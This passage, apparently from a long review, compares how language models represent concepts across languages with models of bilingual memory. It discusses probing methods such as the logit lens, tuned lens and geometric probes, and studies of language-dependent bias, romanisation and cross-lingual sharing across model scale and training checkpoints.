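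Pavlenko's Modified Hierarchical Model keeps the Revised Hierarchical Model's account of how learners come to rely less on L1 words. It replaces the single store of concepts with one that contains shared concepts, concepts specific to each language, and concepts that a learner wrongly treats as shared. In this model, learning a word often requires changing a concept's boundary as well as attaching the new word to it. The model seems to describe learners' errors better than its predecessor, but it makes no numerical predictions and provides little basis for predicting response times.

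### Answers that depend on the language of the prompt

A language model's hidden states also differ between languages in ways that affect its behaviour. Some neurons respond mainly to one language. Averaging a concept's representation over several languages tends to remove a word's secondary senses, as expected if translations share only some senses. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-32B, the hidden states associated with a chatbot's role as an assistant vary by language. Some of the main trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. However, GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts, and no native speaker checked them.

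Most of the evidence concerns models' answers. For *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) collected about 74,000 passages on 14 political and social topics, written in 16 languages by 11 models from five countries. Each combination of model, language and topic had about 30 passages. For each combination, Wang trained a linear probe on the passages' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the texts) to separate those in favour of a position from those against it. Wang then used the probe to score the passages that were supposed to be neutral. These scores give a neutral point, which shows where the model's neutral writing lies relative to its own arguments for and against.

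The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variance in the neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also shifted in similar ways, and the average of the other ten predicted each model's pattern across languages and topics with a mean correlation of 0.61. The models come from five countries, so the pattern they share probably has a common source, such as the text available in each language. It could also come from the measurement, if a single program produced all the embeddings and handled some languages differently.

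In a separate analysis, Wang found that 14.5% of the pairs of arguments for and against were uneven in quality or treatment. These pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and all the models leaned in the same direction.

Two other studies also found that language matters more than the model:

- *AI Bias* put 260 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model.
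- *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) scored eight models' answers from −2 to +2 according to which gender they favoured. The average scores for the five prompt languages had a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 0.11 for the models.

Ratios like these can be misleading, because they are large whenever the models are very similar. A standard deviation of 0.11 on a scale from −2 to +2 is tiny, so five times that is still moderate. This may partly explain why other researchers have found little difference between languages. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked models to judge disputes between countries in English, Russian, French and Chinese, and found only marginal differences. A writer for The Argument, an online magazine, paid people to translate questions into five languages, then asked three models the questions. The models expressed liberal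 values quite consistently in every language.

A third informal test did find a clear shift. In *Do frontier LLMs still express different values*, the models rated how important and how positive topics were for society, from 0 to 100. When prompted in Arabic, they generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to religion. The larger models varied more between languages than the smaller ones, which is evidence against the idea that such differences only reflect weak language skills.

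Translation quality can also change the results a good deal. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on the same questions in English, in human translations and in translations by a language model. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, the models scored 98.8% in English, 94.1% on the human translations and 97.7% on the machine translations, so using the machine translations removed most of the apparent gap between languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which compared five models in three languages on two tests of ideology, warns against reading its estimates as a pure causal effect of language.

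Ordinary conversations are weaker evidence for this view. Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 conversations with Claude in 20 languages and found that Claude's answers were warmer in Arabic and more candid about shortcomings in Dutch (Tran, 2026, *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*). But people who write in Arabic and Dutch may ask for different things or differ in how polite they are.

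### Sounds and connotations

Opinions about immigration are some way from the meaning of a word. Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, tested something closer to it. Their models judged whether each of 648 invented words, such as "doludo", suggested a round or a spiky shape, and whether real words had a positive or negative connotation (their valence). The prompt told the model that it was a native speaker of Dutch or Chinese who knew no other language, or that it was also a speaker of English. These are the percentages of answers that agreed with labels based on English:

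| Speaker the model was to imitate | Llama-3.3, shape | Llama-3.3, valence | Qwen2.5, shape | Qwen2.5, valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.5 | 99.2 | 57.9 | 96.3 |
| Dutch | 64.8 | 56.2 | 66.2 | 21.0 |
| Dutch and English | 51.1 | 49.7 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| Chinese | 60.7 | 86.7 | 13.4 | 35.5 |
| Chinese and English | 50.3 | 82.8 | 19.3 | 25.8 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the language of the prompt changes how the models judge words, but the reported size of the changes is doubtful. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 21% means that Qwen either reversed most of the English judgements or gave answers that the scoring did not recognise. Unrecognised answers explain at least part of the low score, since an answer such as "joyful" counted as wrong when the label was "positive".

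Yuan and colleagues also suggest that the models pick up differences between speakers of different languages. An earlier study of people had found that Chinese speakers tend to hear unfamiliar words beginning with a nasal sound, such as "m" or "n", as positive, while Dutch speakers tend to hear them as negative. One example in their paper is the word for "problem", which is "probleem" in Dutch and "ma fan" in Chinese. Qwen called it positive when prompted in Dutch and negative when prompted in Chinese. If the "m" in "ma fan" had influenced Qwen's answers as it influences people, one would expect the reverse.

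Simple classifiers could also predict both judgements from Llama's hidden states, more easily in the later layers. They predicted connotation more reliably with Chinese prompts than with Dutch ones. The differences therefore appear in the hidden states as well as in the final choice of words, but they could still arise after the model has identified the concept.

### Different concepts or different associated text

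If a model completes a sentence about refugees differently in English and Swahili, it may have two concepts of a refugee. Or it may have one concept, about which English and Swahili writers tend to say different things. In the notation used for shared concepts, with a remainder like the one in Mathewson's analysis, the hidden state is

$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell + r_{C,\ell}$$

where $r_{C,\ell}$ is specific to one concept in one language. On the first explanation, the remainder carries part of the meaning. On the second, it could be zero, and the model's answers would still vary because its later layers combine $z_C$ with the language $z_\ell$ when they choose what to write.

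Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) give both explanations in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, which compares 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. Its completions contained stereotypes about equally often in both languages (43.4% and 44.8%), but the rate for race and ethnicity rose from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged that only 44.6% of the paired English and Swahili completions had similar meanings. This figure needs a baseline, because GPT-5.2 might also complete two English versions of the same sentence differently.

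To choose between the explanations, Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B, with 27 pairs of prompts. The predicted tokens for English and Swahili diverged gradually through the layers instead of suddenly at the end. They regard this as preliminary evidence for separate concepts, but it seems weak even as preliminary evidence because the lens shows only tokens. A model that is about to write Swahili should give Swahili tokens increasing probability whether or not it uses the same concept for both languages.

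Activation patching would be a better test. Researchers could take the hidden state for "refugee" from a Swahili prompt, subtract the average difference between Swahili and English hidden states, and insert the result into an English prompt. If the concepts differ, the model's English answer should have the content it normally gives in Swahili. If only the associated text differs, the English answer should hardly change.

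Another test is to state the culture separately from the language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* did this with 10 models, 63 survey questions and 11 languages, and found that both the language and an explicit cultural perspective changed the answers. *We're Cooked!* (2026) describes earlier research in which models favoured the territorial claims of the country whose language the prompt was in, but telling the model to adopt a persona easily changed this preference. A model that can give either country's view in the same language must have access to both, which fits the second explanation better.

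The gender study supports the same view. The models reproduced a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly, but favoured men when they wrote media content in several local languages. They apparently had the information but did not use it when writing. Their answers to English prompts stayed close to neutral whichever of the four countries the prompts mentioned. Grammatical gender is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the answers shifted towards men in Yoruba, which lacks it, but not in Hausa, which has it.

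Unlike the Belgian experiment, none of these studies tests the boundaries of a concept. Researchers could show the same 25 bottles to a model that accepts images, ask it to name them in Dutch and French, and then ask in each language which ones are most alike. If its naming followed each language's own pattern but its similarity judgements agreed across the two, the model would resemble the Russian–English bilinguals who named jealousy differently in each language but sorted it the same way in both.

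## Does the English signal come from the model or from the measuring tool?

The logit lens always returns tokens, and most tokens belong to some language, so it cannot return a language-neutral concept such as FLOWER. If a model's middle layers did hold such a concept, the lens would still rank some word first. The English words that Wendler and colleagues found in the middle layers of Llama-2 might therefore reflect what those layers contain, or only how the lens converts their contents into tokens.

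### How a neutral state can look English

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a hidden state has only two entries. The first is the strength of the concept FLOWER. The second is language, with negative values for English and positive values for Chinese. The unembedding's row for "flower" is (1.0, −0.5) and its row for 花 is (0.6, 0.5), so the English token has the stronger link to the concept. A state of (3, 0), which favours neither language, gives these logits:

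$$\text{flower: } 3(1.0) + 0(-0.5) = 3.0 \qquad\qquad \text{花: } 3(0.6) + 0(0.5) = 1.8$$

If these are the only two tokens, "flower" gets a probability of 77%. Suppose later layers then add a Chinese signal, changing the state to (3, 2). The logits become 2.0 and 2.8, and 花 gets 69%. The lens shows English first and then Chinese, although the state never contained an English signal.

For any state $(c, y)$, the logit for "flower" exceeds the logit for 花 by $0.4c - y$. If a model first strengthens the concept and only then adds the language, the probability of the English word will rise and then fall, much as it does in Llama-2. Wendler and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that English tokens rank first because they have a larger concept component. But a state of (1, −0.8), which does contain an English signal, also gives "flower" a lead of 1.2 and a probability of 77%, so the lens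 gives the same result for it as for a state with the same lead but no English signal.

The English advantage in this example comes from the unembedding, which is part of the model. The lens applies it earlier than the model does. So the bias towards English could be real without being evidence of what happens in the middle layers.

The logit lens also assumes that the middle layers represent information in the same form as the last one, and *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) notes that this assumption is often false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measured one consequence in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

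If the lens were biased toward certain tokens, and most of those were English, it would exaggerate English on every prompt. But this bias would not explain why the English word in its output is so often the correct translation. The lens results are therefore much better evidence that the middle layers contain the concept than that they contain English.

### Three probes of the same hidden states

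Bayazit and colleagues applied three probes to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. One was the ordinary logit lens. Another was the tuned lens, which adjusts the hidden state before applying the unembedding:

$$z = U\,(A_j h^{(j)} + b_j)$$

Researchers choose the matrix $A_j$ and the vector $b_j$ for each layer $j$ so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The vector stands in for what later layers add on average, and the matrix corrects for differences in how the layers represent information.

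The remaining probe is geometric and does not use the unembedding. For each layer, Bayazit and colleagues collected hidden states from up to 100 texts in each language and fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to them, with mean $\mu_\ell$ and variances $\Sigma_\ell$. The probability that a new state $h$ belongs to language $\ell$ is then

$$q(\ell) = \frac{N(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k N(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

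where $N$ is the density of the distribution. This probe measures which language's typical states the new one resembles, whereas a lens measures which words the state would produce.

The two-entry example shows how the results can differ. Suppose that states from English text centre on −1 along the language axis and states from Chinese text centre on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the concept axis does not distinguish them:

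| State | Logit lens | Geometric probe |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0): no language signal | English, 77% | English, 82% |
| (3, 1): weak Chinese signal | English, 55% | Chinese, 82% |
| (3, 2): strong Chinese signal | Chinese, 69% | Chinese, 99% |

In the second row, the probes give different results although both are working as intended. In the first row, both classify the state as English although it is neutral. Like the lens, the geometric probe has no category for a state that belongs to none of the languages on its list, because it has to divide its probability among them.

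### Where the probes disagree

Bayazit and colleagues began with prompts that have known answers. English competed least with the target language in Apertus, and the target language also rose earlier there than in Llama-2 and Aya-23. The target language stood out more clearly when the models only had to copy a word than when they filled a gap in a sentence.

They then used 882 questions in ten non-English languages. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from the hidden states in the middle of each question and used a program to identify their language. The ordinary logit lens found considerably more English here than on the prompts with known answers. The tuned lens mostly found the language of the question. The geometric probe also found much less English than the ordinary lens, especially in the third quarter of the layers. This gap was widest in moderately multilingual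 models such as Llama-3.1.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* also used the ordinary lens to measure the percentages of words routed through English, so those percentages may be specific to that lens. The paper's steering experiments do not depend on the lens.

Bayazit and colleagues also counted pivots, cases in which a probe's most probable language was not the language of the question. With the geometric probe, the models differed as follows:

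- In Llama-2, the pivots went partly to English and partly to other languages. The states lost their clear language near the start and regained it in the middle and late layers.
- In Aya-23, pivots to English rose sharply for part of the way through the layers and then fell.
- In Apertus, almost all pivots went to languages other than English, and no language was clearly dominant until the late layers.
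- In OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English, the probe assigned the states confidently to a single language in nearly every layer.

The Aya-23 result is the best evidence here that the English signal doesn't come only from the unembedding, since this probe doesn't use the unembedding. But the first row of the table is a reason for caution. If typical English states lie near the middle of the states for all the languages, a mixed state will register as English on this probe too.

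These numbers depend partly on the researchers' choices. Pivots generally became more common when the number of candidate languages rose from nine to 21, because there were more languages to choose from. Neither the subject of the questions nor training the models to follow instructions made much difference.

### OLMo-2 and Apertus during training

Versions of OLMo-2 and Apertus from different stages of training are public, so Bayazit and colleagues repeated the comparison at ten points between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens. This time they counted only confident pivots, where a language other than the text's own had a probability of at least 60%.

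In OLMo-2, the geometric probe assigned states to one language with high confidence from the earliest version and found few confident pivots. With the logit lens, the dominant language became stable only after the first 20% to 30% of training. The logit lens also found a larger number of confident pivots, and that number slowly grew. In Apertus, the results from both probes changed abruptly between about 20% and 40% of training, after which the top language in the late layers had an average probability of around 0.9. The two probes seldom identified the same language at any stage in either model, and their agreement was lower in Apertus.

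OLMo-2 looks similar to the case in the second row of the table. The languages are separate in its hidden states, but English words still score well when the lens decodes those states.

The changes during training also show that the readings depend on the model and not just on the probe, because a fixed bias in the method would give much the same reading every time. However, training changes the unembedding as well as the layers before it. Researchers could separate the two effects by applying one version's unembedding to the next version's hidden states. If this gave the same reading as the next version's own unembedding, the change would lie in the hidden states.

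### The dispute over the tuned lens

The tuned lens might correct any misreading of the middle layers by the ordinary lens, but Wendler and colleagues decided against it because researchers train it to reproduce the model's final answer, which in these experiments is not in English. If a middle layer held the English word "flower", the training would teach the lens to turn it into 花, which would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. Bayazit and colleagues accept that this may partly explain why their tuned lens found so little English.

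A good reply to this is that the tuned lens makes the same adjustment to every text, so it can't single out texts that need a Chinese answer unless the hidden state contains that information. Bayazit and colleagues also trained theirs on balanced text in 27 languages. In the two-entry example, a tuned lens that doubled the language entry would turn (3, 1) into (3, 2), changing the reading from 55% English to 69% Chinese, but would leave (3, 0) unchanged. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens's output, and found that removing them tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

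So if the tuned lens gives 花 at layer 50, the model already has the information that the answer should be Chinese. This counts against the idea that the model produces an English word before it has information about the target language. But the state could still contain "flower" together with a signal to answer in Chinese, and the tuned lens could combine them into 花 several layers before the model does. Wendler and colleagues' objection still applies to that case.

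Bayazit and colleagues treat the disagreement as a sign that the probes measure different things, which seems the right conclusion from their data. They do not declare any of the probes correct. Nobody can observe a model's latent language directly to check the probes against it, and the researchers did not change any hidden states to see what would happen.

### Problems with the geometric probe

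The geometric probe avoids the unembedding, but its preprocessing can discard the information it needs. Before fitting the distributions, Bayazit and colleagues reduced the hidden states to the directions that account for 98% of their variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined a measure of language sharing built in the same way, in 21 models from five other families.

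In every model that scored high on this measure, two directions were enough to account for 98% of the variance in the highest-scoring layer, even where the hidden state had 5,120 entries. Holmström and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell ten languages apart. In the high-scoring layers, a classifier using only the retained directions did no better than chance, while one using the discarded directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. The languages looked thoroughly mixed because the method had discarded the directions that distinguished them.

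The measure also failed in the opposite direction. It showed almost no sharing in the multilingual model XGLM-4.5B, similar to its result for OPT-6.7B, a mainly English model. Yet when the researchers trained the models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, XGLM scored 0.55, closer to the multilingual BLOOM-7.1B (0.60) than to OPT (0.41).

Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus were not among the 21 models, so their hidden states may not collapse in this way. Whether they do matters most for Apertus, where no language dominates before the late layers. That could be because the languages share a representation or because the probe discards the difference between them.

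### Latin letters that are not English

The accuracy of a lens reading also depends on the rule that assigns tokens to languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese tokens, because the two languages share many characters, and reported only English against everything else. Words in Latin letters can also be hard to assign. When Llama-2-13B translates "flower" into Malayalam written in Latin letters, the lens shows "push". This is the beginning of "pushpam", but out of context most people would take it for English.

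In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) found that such spellings can appear even when the answer is in another script. They call this latent romanisation. In one example, Llama-2-7B translates the French "porte" (door) into Hindi as दरवाज़ा ("darwaza" in Latin letters). Between layers 20 and 29, the lens sometimes shows pieces such as "aza" before the Hindi characters.

They measured this by looking for pieces of the romanised word with a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers. Romanised pieces appeared in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. In most of these languages, the pieces appeared at a given layer in at most 1% of cases when the model was about to write a word's first token, and in up to 20% when it was about to write the last.

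Saji and colleagues propose that romanisation is a bridge between a concept and its word in the target language, but it looks more like part of the spelling process. Such a bridge should be most useful at the first token, when the model has to choose the word, yet romanised pieces are rarest there. By the last token, the model mainly has to finish spelling a word it has already chosen. Under either interpretation, a researcher who searched the late layers only for English and Hindi words would miss the romanised pieces.

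Saji and colleagues also tried activation patching. They took hidden states for a concept from Hindi prompts, written either in Hindi script or in Latin letters, and inserted them into a translation from Malayalam into Italian. The two scripts had almost identical effects on the answer. This is good evidence that the model forms much the same concept from either spelling. The experiment does not test whether a romanised spelling comes before the Hindi one in the output.

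### What a probe can establish without an intervention

If a probe finds a word or a language in a hidden state, the information is there and a simple calculation can extract it, but the later layers may not use it. For example, Qian and Scherrer (2026) report in *Language Defaults Before Content* that a small set of features in the late layers of Gemma 3 distinguished Norwegian Nynorsk from Swedish very well, but changing those features at the last position did not change the language of the output.

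Failing to find something is even weaker evidence, because the probe may have discarded it or looked for it in the wrong form. But such a failure can still count against a general claim. If all capable multilingual models worked through English words, we would expect strong English signals in Apertus, the most multilingual model that Bayazit and colleagues tested. Neither the lens nor the geometric probe gave English much probability in Apertus's late layers.

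Probes are also useful for deciding where to intervene. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (*The Latin Substrate*, 2026) used the lens on models converting words from one script to another and found romanised spellings, but they treated this only as a sign of what one can decode. They then looked for the attention heads that control the script. When they replaced the outputs of five heads in Llama-3.1-8B throughout the answer, every reply to a romanised Hindi prompt changed to Hindi script. Switching off ten heads changed 20% of the Hindi-script replies to Latin letters, and never changed Latin-letter replies to Hindi script. Latin letters therefore seem to be a weak default in this model. The lens could not have shown this. Similarly, Qian and Scherrer needed patching experiments to show that an English default in the middle layers can change a model's output.

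## Does sharing grow with scale and training as it grows with fluency?

According to the Revised Hierarchical Model, the link from a second-language word to its concept grows stronger with practice. Practice has no single counterpart in language models, but developers can build a larger model or train one on more text. Either change might lead the model to use the same representation of a concept in more languages.

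### Larger models

Anthropic compared, layer by layer, the features that models used for paragraphs and their translations. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese. The languages in these pairs don't share an alphabet, so similar spelling is unlikely to explain the difference.

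This proportion is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either, so doubling it does not double the number of shared features. If each text activates $n$ features and $s$ of them are active in both, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{s}{2n-s} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{s}{n} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

If $J$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, the shared part of each text's features grows from 33% to 57%.

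Comparing two models cannot establish a trend with size, because the models may also differ in their training text, how long they trained and how well the researchers' features describe them. Sharing can vary widely between model families. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma shared about 90% of its features between languages, while the figure was below 15% in 37 of the 78 combinations of model and layer it covers. A twofold difference between two models could therefore have little to do with size.

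Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a simple rule converts one into the other. The two spellings of a sentence have exactly the same meaning but no tokens in common. Karne used 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and measured the same kind of overlap at three or four layers of each model:

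| Texts compared | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in both scripts | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| A sentence and its paraphrase in the other script | About 0.48 | About 0.48 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.25 | 0.16 |

In the smallest model, the overlap between two spellings of one sentence was only 0.08 higher than the overlap between two unrelated sentences. This gap grew to 0.44 in larger models, and more than half of the growth came from a fall in the overlap between unrelated sentences. Paraphrases overlapped no more than before, so the gap between them and unrelated sentences rose from about 0.06 to 0.27 entirely because of that fall. Larger models therefore mainly seem to have features that are more specific to a meaning and respond to it in either script.

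This is fairly good evidence for an effect of size within one family, but it concerns two spellings of one language. A second study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases, which share only their meaning. Across 300 sentences, the average feature overlap in the largest Gemma was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The versions with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters showed the same general pattern, so a model does not have to be very large to share features between languages.

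Even in the largest model, features shared by two widely used languages could be less reliable in a third. Karne selected features that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatically written labels described a meaning. These features failed to respond to the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as they failed to respond to an English paraphrase.

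Results for grammar are less consistent. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose a verb ending to match its subject, such as the Spanish "como" (I eat) or "comes" (you eat). They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another and measured how far this restored the right ending. This gave them a map of the heads that mattered in each language. Across 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation between pairs of maps was 0.59.

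Gidi and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12 models of about 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using fewer languages. In some families the maps became more alike as the models grew, while in others the similarity levelled off or hardly changed. Greater accuracy in a language did not reliably go with greater similarity. Even if size increases sharing in general, it does not do so for every kind of processing.

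More sharing also does not necessarily make a model equally good in every language. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen-3.5 on tasks for AI agents in 11 languages. The smallest model scored 8.1 percentage points higher in English than its average in the other ten languages. The gap was 12.7 points for the largest model, which scored 31.6% in English but 9.2% in Hindi. A gap in percentage points can widen just because all the scores rise. Still, we might expect the gap to shrink if the larger models did most of their processing in a representation that all 11 languages could use equally well.

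### Shared concepts in the early versions of EuroLLM

The effect of training is easier to study than the effect of size, because versions of a model saved during training, called checkpoints, have the same design and vocabulary. Gidi and colleagues found that the maps for different languages in BLOOM-1.7B generally became more alike over eight checkpoints.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) examined 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, mostly from European languages. They used the patching method of Dumas and colleagues with a larger and more varied set of 398 nouns. For instance, they averaged the hidden states for MILL over many pairs of languages and inserted the average while the model translated the Estonian word for "skirt".

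Across the checkpoints, for most pairs of languages, the patched model usually produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as the unpatched model translated it. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concept spaces arise early and then improve. The test is relative, so an early checkpoint could pass it while translating poorly if the averaged state worked as well as the original word.

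The researchers also tested more directly whether English comes first, using hidden states from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. If EuroLLM had first formed English concepts and attached other languages to them later, these states should have worked much better than the multilingual average at the early checkpoints. They had only a small initial advantage when the answer was in English. When the answer was in Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the average, which contained no English, and sometimes did worse. This is fairly strong evidence against an early stage in which only English words had usable concepts.

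Languages with a larger share of the training text connected better to the shared concepts. Patching helped most when the answer was in English, less when it was in Chinese and least when it was in Russian. For the least common concepts, patching made translations from French and Spanish into English worse, probably because the languages' representations of these concepts did not match well enough for averaging them to help.

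### When a better score is only a change of sense

Körner and colleagues scored an answer as correct only if it matched the expected word exactly. They then had native speakers look at the answers, and some of the apparent improvements turned out to be switches from one correct translation to another. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the dataset expected "attorney". The unpatched model sometimes answered "avocado", and patching raised the score by changing the answer to "attorney". Patching also changed the answer for the Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow".

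Few other languages use one word for both lawyers and avocados, so the average loses the second sense. Patching also stopped the model from copying words that exist in both languages with different meanings. The model had left the French "tour" unchanged, but with the averaged state it correctly wrote "tower". Neither change means that the model became better at translating. The same effects may explain some of the benefit that Dumas and colleagues found from averaging, although their concepts were easy to draw and may therefore be less ambiguous.

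The native speakers also sorted the mistakes and judged more of them partly right, such as "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt", than simply wrong. So even when the inserted state did not specify the exact word, it usually contained part of the meaning.

In the last tenth of training, exact matches became more common, while the proportion of synonyms stayed about the same. Körner and colleagues attribute this to translated texts that EuroLLM's developers added at that stage, which linked many languages to one another and not just to English. That is plausible, but the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% then, so the cause is uncertain.

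The 26 checkpoints are on average about 150 billion tokens apart, so a stage in which each language had its own concepts could have begun and ended before the first checkpoint.

### Copying before translating

For *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained their own model to study this earlier period. It also has 1.7 billion parameters. They saved it every 185 million tokens, 200 times in all, so the whole run covers about 37 billion tokens, less than 1% of EuroLLM's training. Half of the text was English, and the rest was split equally among eight other languages, including Chinese and Japanese. They did not deliberately include translations.

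They tested the model on 100 concepts in all 72 ordered pairs of the nine languages. Each prompt gave five examples of translated words and then a word to translate. The main events were:

| Tokens of training | Result |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | Copying a word from the five examples peaks at 33.6% of answers |
| 7.5 billion | Copying the word to be translated becomes the more common error |
| 7–15 billion | Wrong copying of both kinds levels off, at up to 56.3% of answers |
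| 9.5 billion | The model repeats a word on request 94.1% of the time |
| About 11 billion | First correct translations that share no token with the original |
| About 37 billion | Average accuracy of 32.1% |

The model first learned pairs that are spelled the same, then pairs with some tokens in common, and last those with none. Copying sometimes works, as with "incorrectamente", which is correct in both Spanish and Portuguese. But when asked for the French equivalent of the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), the model copied the first token, "irr", and completed it as "irréparable" instead of "erroné".

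To find out when the mechanisms for real translation developed, Körner and colleagues combined layers 10–15 from earlier checkpoints with layers 0–9 and 16–23 from the final model. With middle layers from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy, and with those from 25 billion it reached 98%. The middle layers were therefore nearly fully developed about halfway through training, before the rest of the model could use them fully. Putting only the final model's middle layers into an earlier checkpoint did not help.

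This result may overstate how much the early middle layers contributed, because the final outer layers might translate fairly well with little help from them. Running the final model without its middle layers would show how much those layers add. The result still fits the EuroLLM finding well, because in both models, representations that could support translation seem to have existed before the model translated reliably.

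Copying and translating also depend partly on different components. When the researchers halved the strength of a few attention components in layers 0–2, the model copied the original word less often, but its translation accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points, mostly in pairs where copying gives the right answer. So the later model does not translate "irrtümlich" by copying it and then correcting the copy.

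### Neurons that become shared

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) found evidence that concepts begin as language-specific. They studied 200 concepts, such as EARTHQUAKE and JOY, mainly in BLOOM-560M. For each concept and language, they took sentences that contained the concept and sentences that did not, then selected the 500 neurons whose activity best distinguished the two sets.

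Early in training, the 500 best neurons for a concept in one language mostly differed from the 500 best in another. By the end, about a sixth of them, or roughly 83, were the same for any two languages. Two random sets of 500 would have only two or three in common, since the model has roughly 100,000 such neurons. Most of the shared neurons were in the middle layers.

The researchers then set the neurons for a concept to the values they typically took when the concept was present, and let the model write freely. At step 10,000, the neurons they had found with Spanish sentences about earthquakes mostly led to Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, the same procedure mostly produced English text about them. Riemenschneider and Frank think the model runs out of room for a separate representation of a concept in every language, so it compresses them into one.

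The change in output is good evidence that the later neurons carried the concept without specifying Spanish, but it doesn't show that the concept had become equally available in every language. Neurons found with Swahili sentences never produced Swahili text. English was the most common language in the training text, and the model may default to it when nothing indicates another language.

This seems to conflict with the claim that EuroLLM had shared concepts from an early stage, but the studies measure different things. Patching succeeds if the model can use a concept from other languages at all, while the neuron test requires the same neurons to be the best indicators of that concept across languages. A model could pass the first test long before the second. Part of the disagreement may also be over what counts as "early", since much had already happened in the smaller training run by 37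 billion tokens.

Models seem to need little translated text to learn to share concepts across languages. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four English–Finnish models on 200 billion tokens each, of which translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5%. The correlation between the two languages' hidden states peaked at about 0.7 in all four, so the translations hardly affected how much the languages shared, though they may have made the sharing start sooner. Even the 0% model may have seen some translations, since ordinary web text probably includes a few.

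### When similarity is not sharing

Several of these measures show only that hidden states for two languages have become more alike, which might happen for reasons other than shared concepts. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language. As the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, their representations of translated sentences became steadily more similar in structure. The models had no parameters in common, so none could use a concept that another had learned. Their representations may have become similar just because people write about much the same world in every language. Patching and shared neurons are better evidence of sharing because they involve parts of one model that both languages use.

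Greater similarity may also bring no practical benefit. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with 1 billion parameters, some on a single language and others on English and a second language. They measured alignment as the proportion of sentences whose hidden state was closer to that of their translation than to any other. Alignment generally rose over 30 billion tokens of training, and it rose most for the English-Arabic and English-Chinese pairs.

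The researchers also varied how many languages the model's vocabulary covered. English and German reached 90% alignment at layer 13 with a vocabulary designed for 419 languages, and at layer 10 with one designed for just those two. But the smaller vocabulary did not make English training more useful for the other language. To measure this, they compared each bilingual model with one trained on the same amount of the other language and no English. Adding English improved performance in French, made little difference in German, and reduced performance in Arabic and Chinese. This order was the same with every vocabulary. Alignment is therefore a poor measure of how much training on one language helps another.

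### What misleads beginners and fluent speakers

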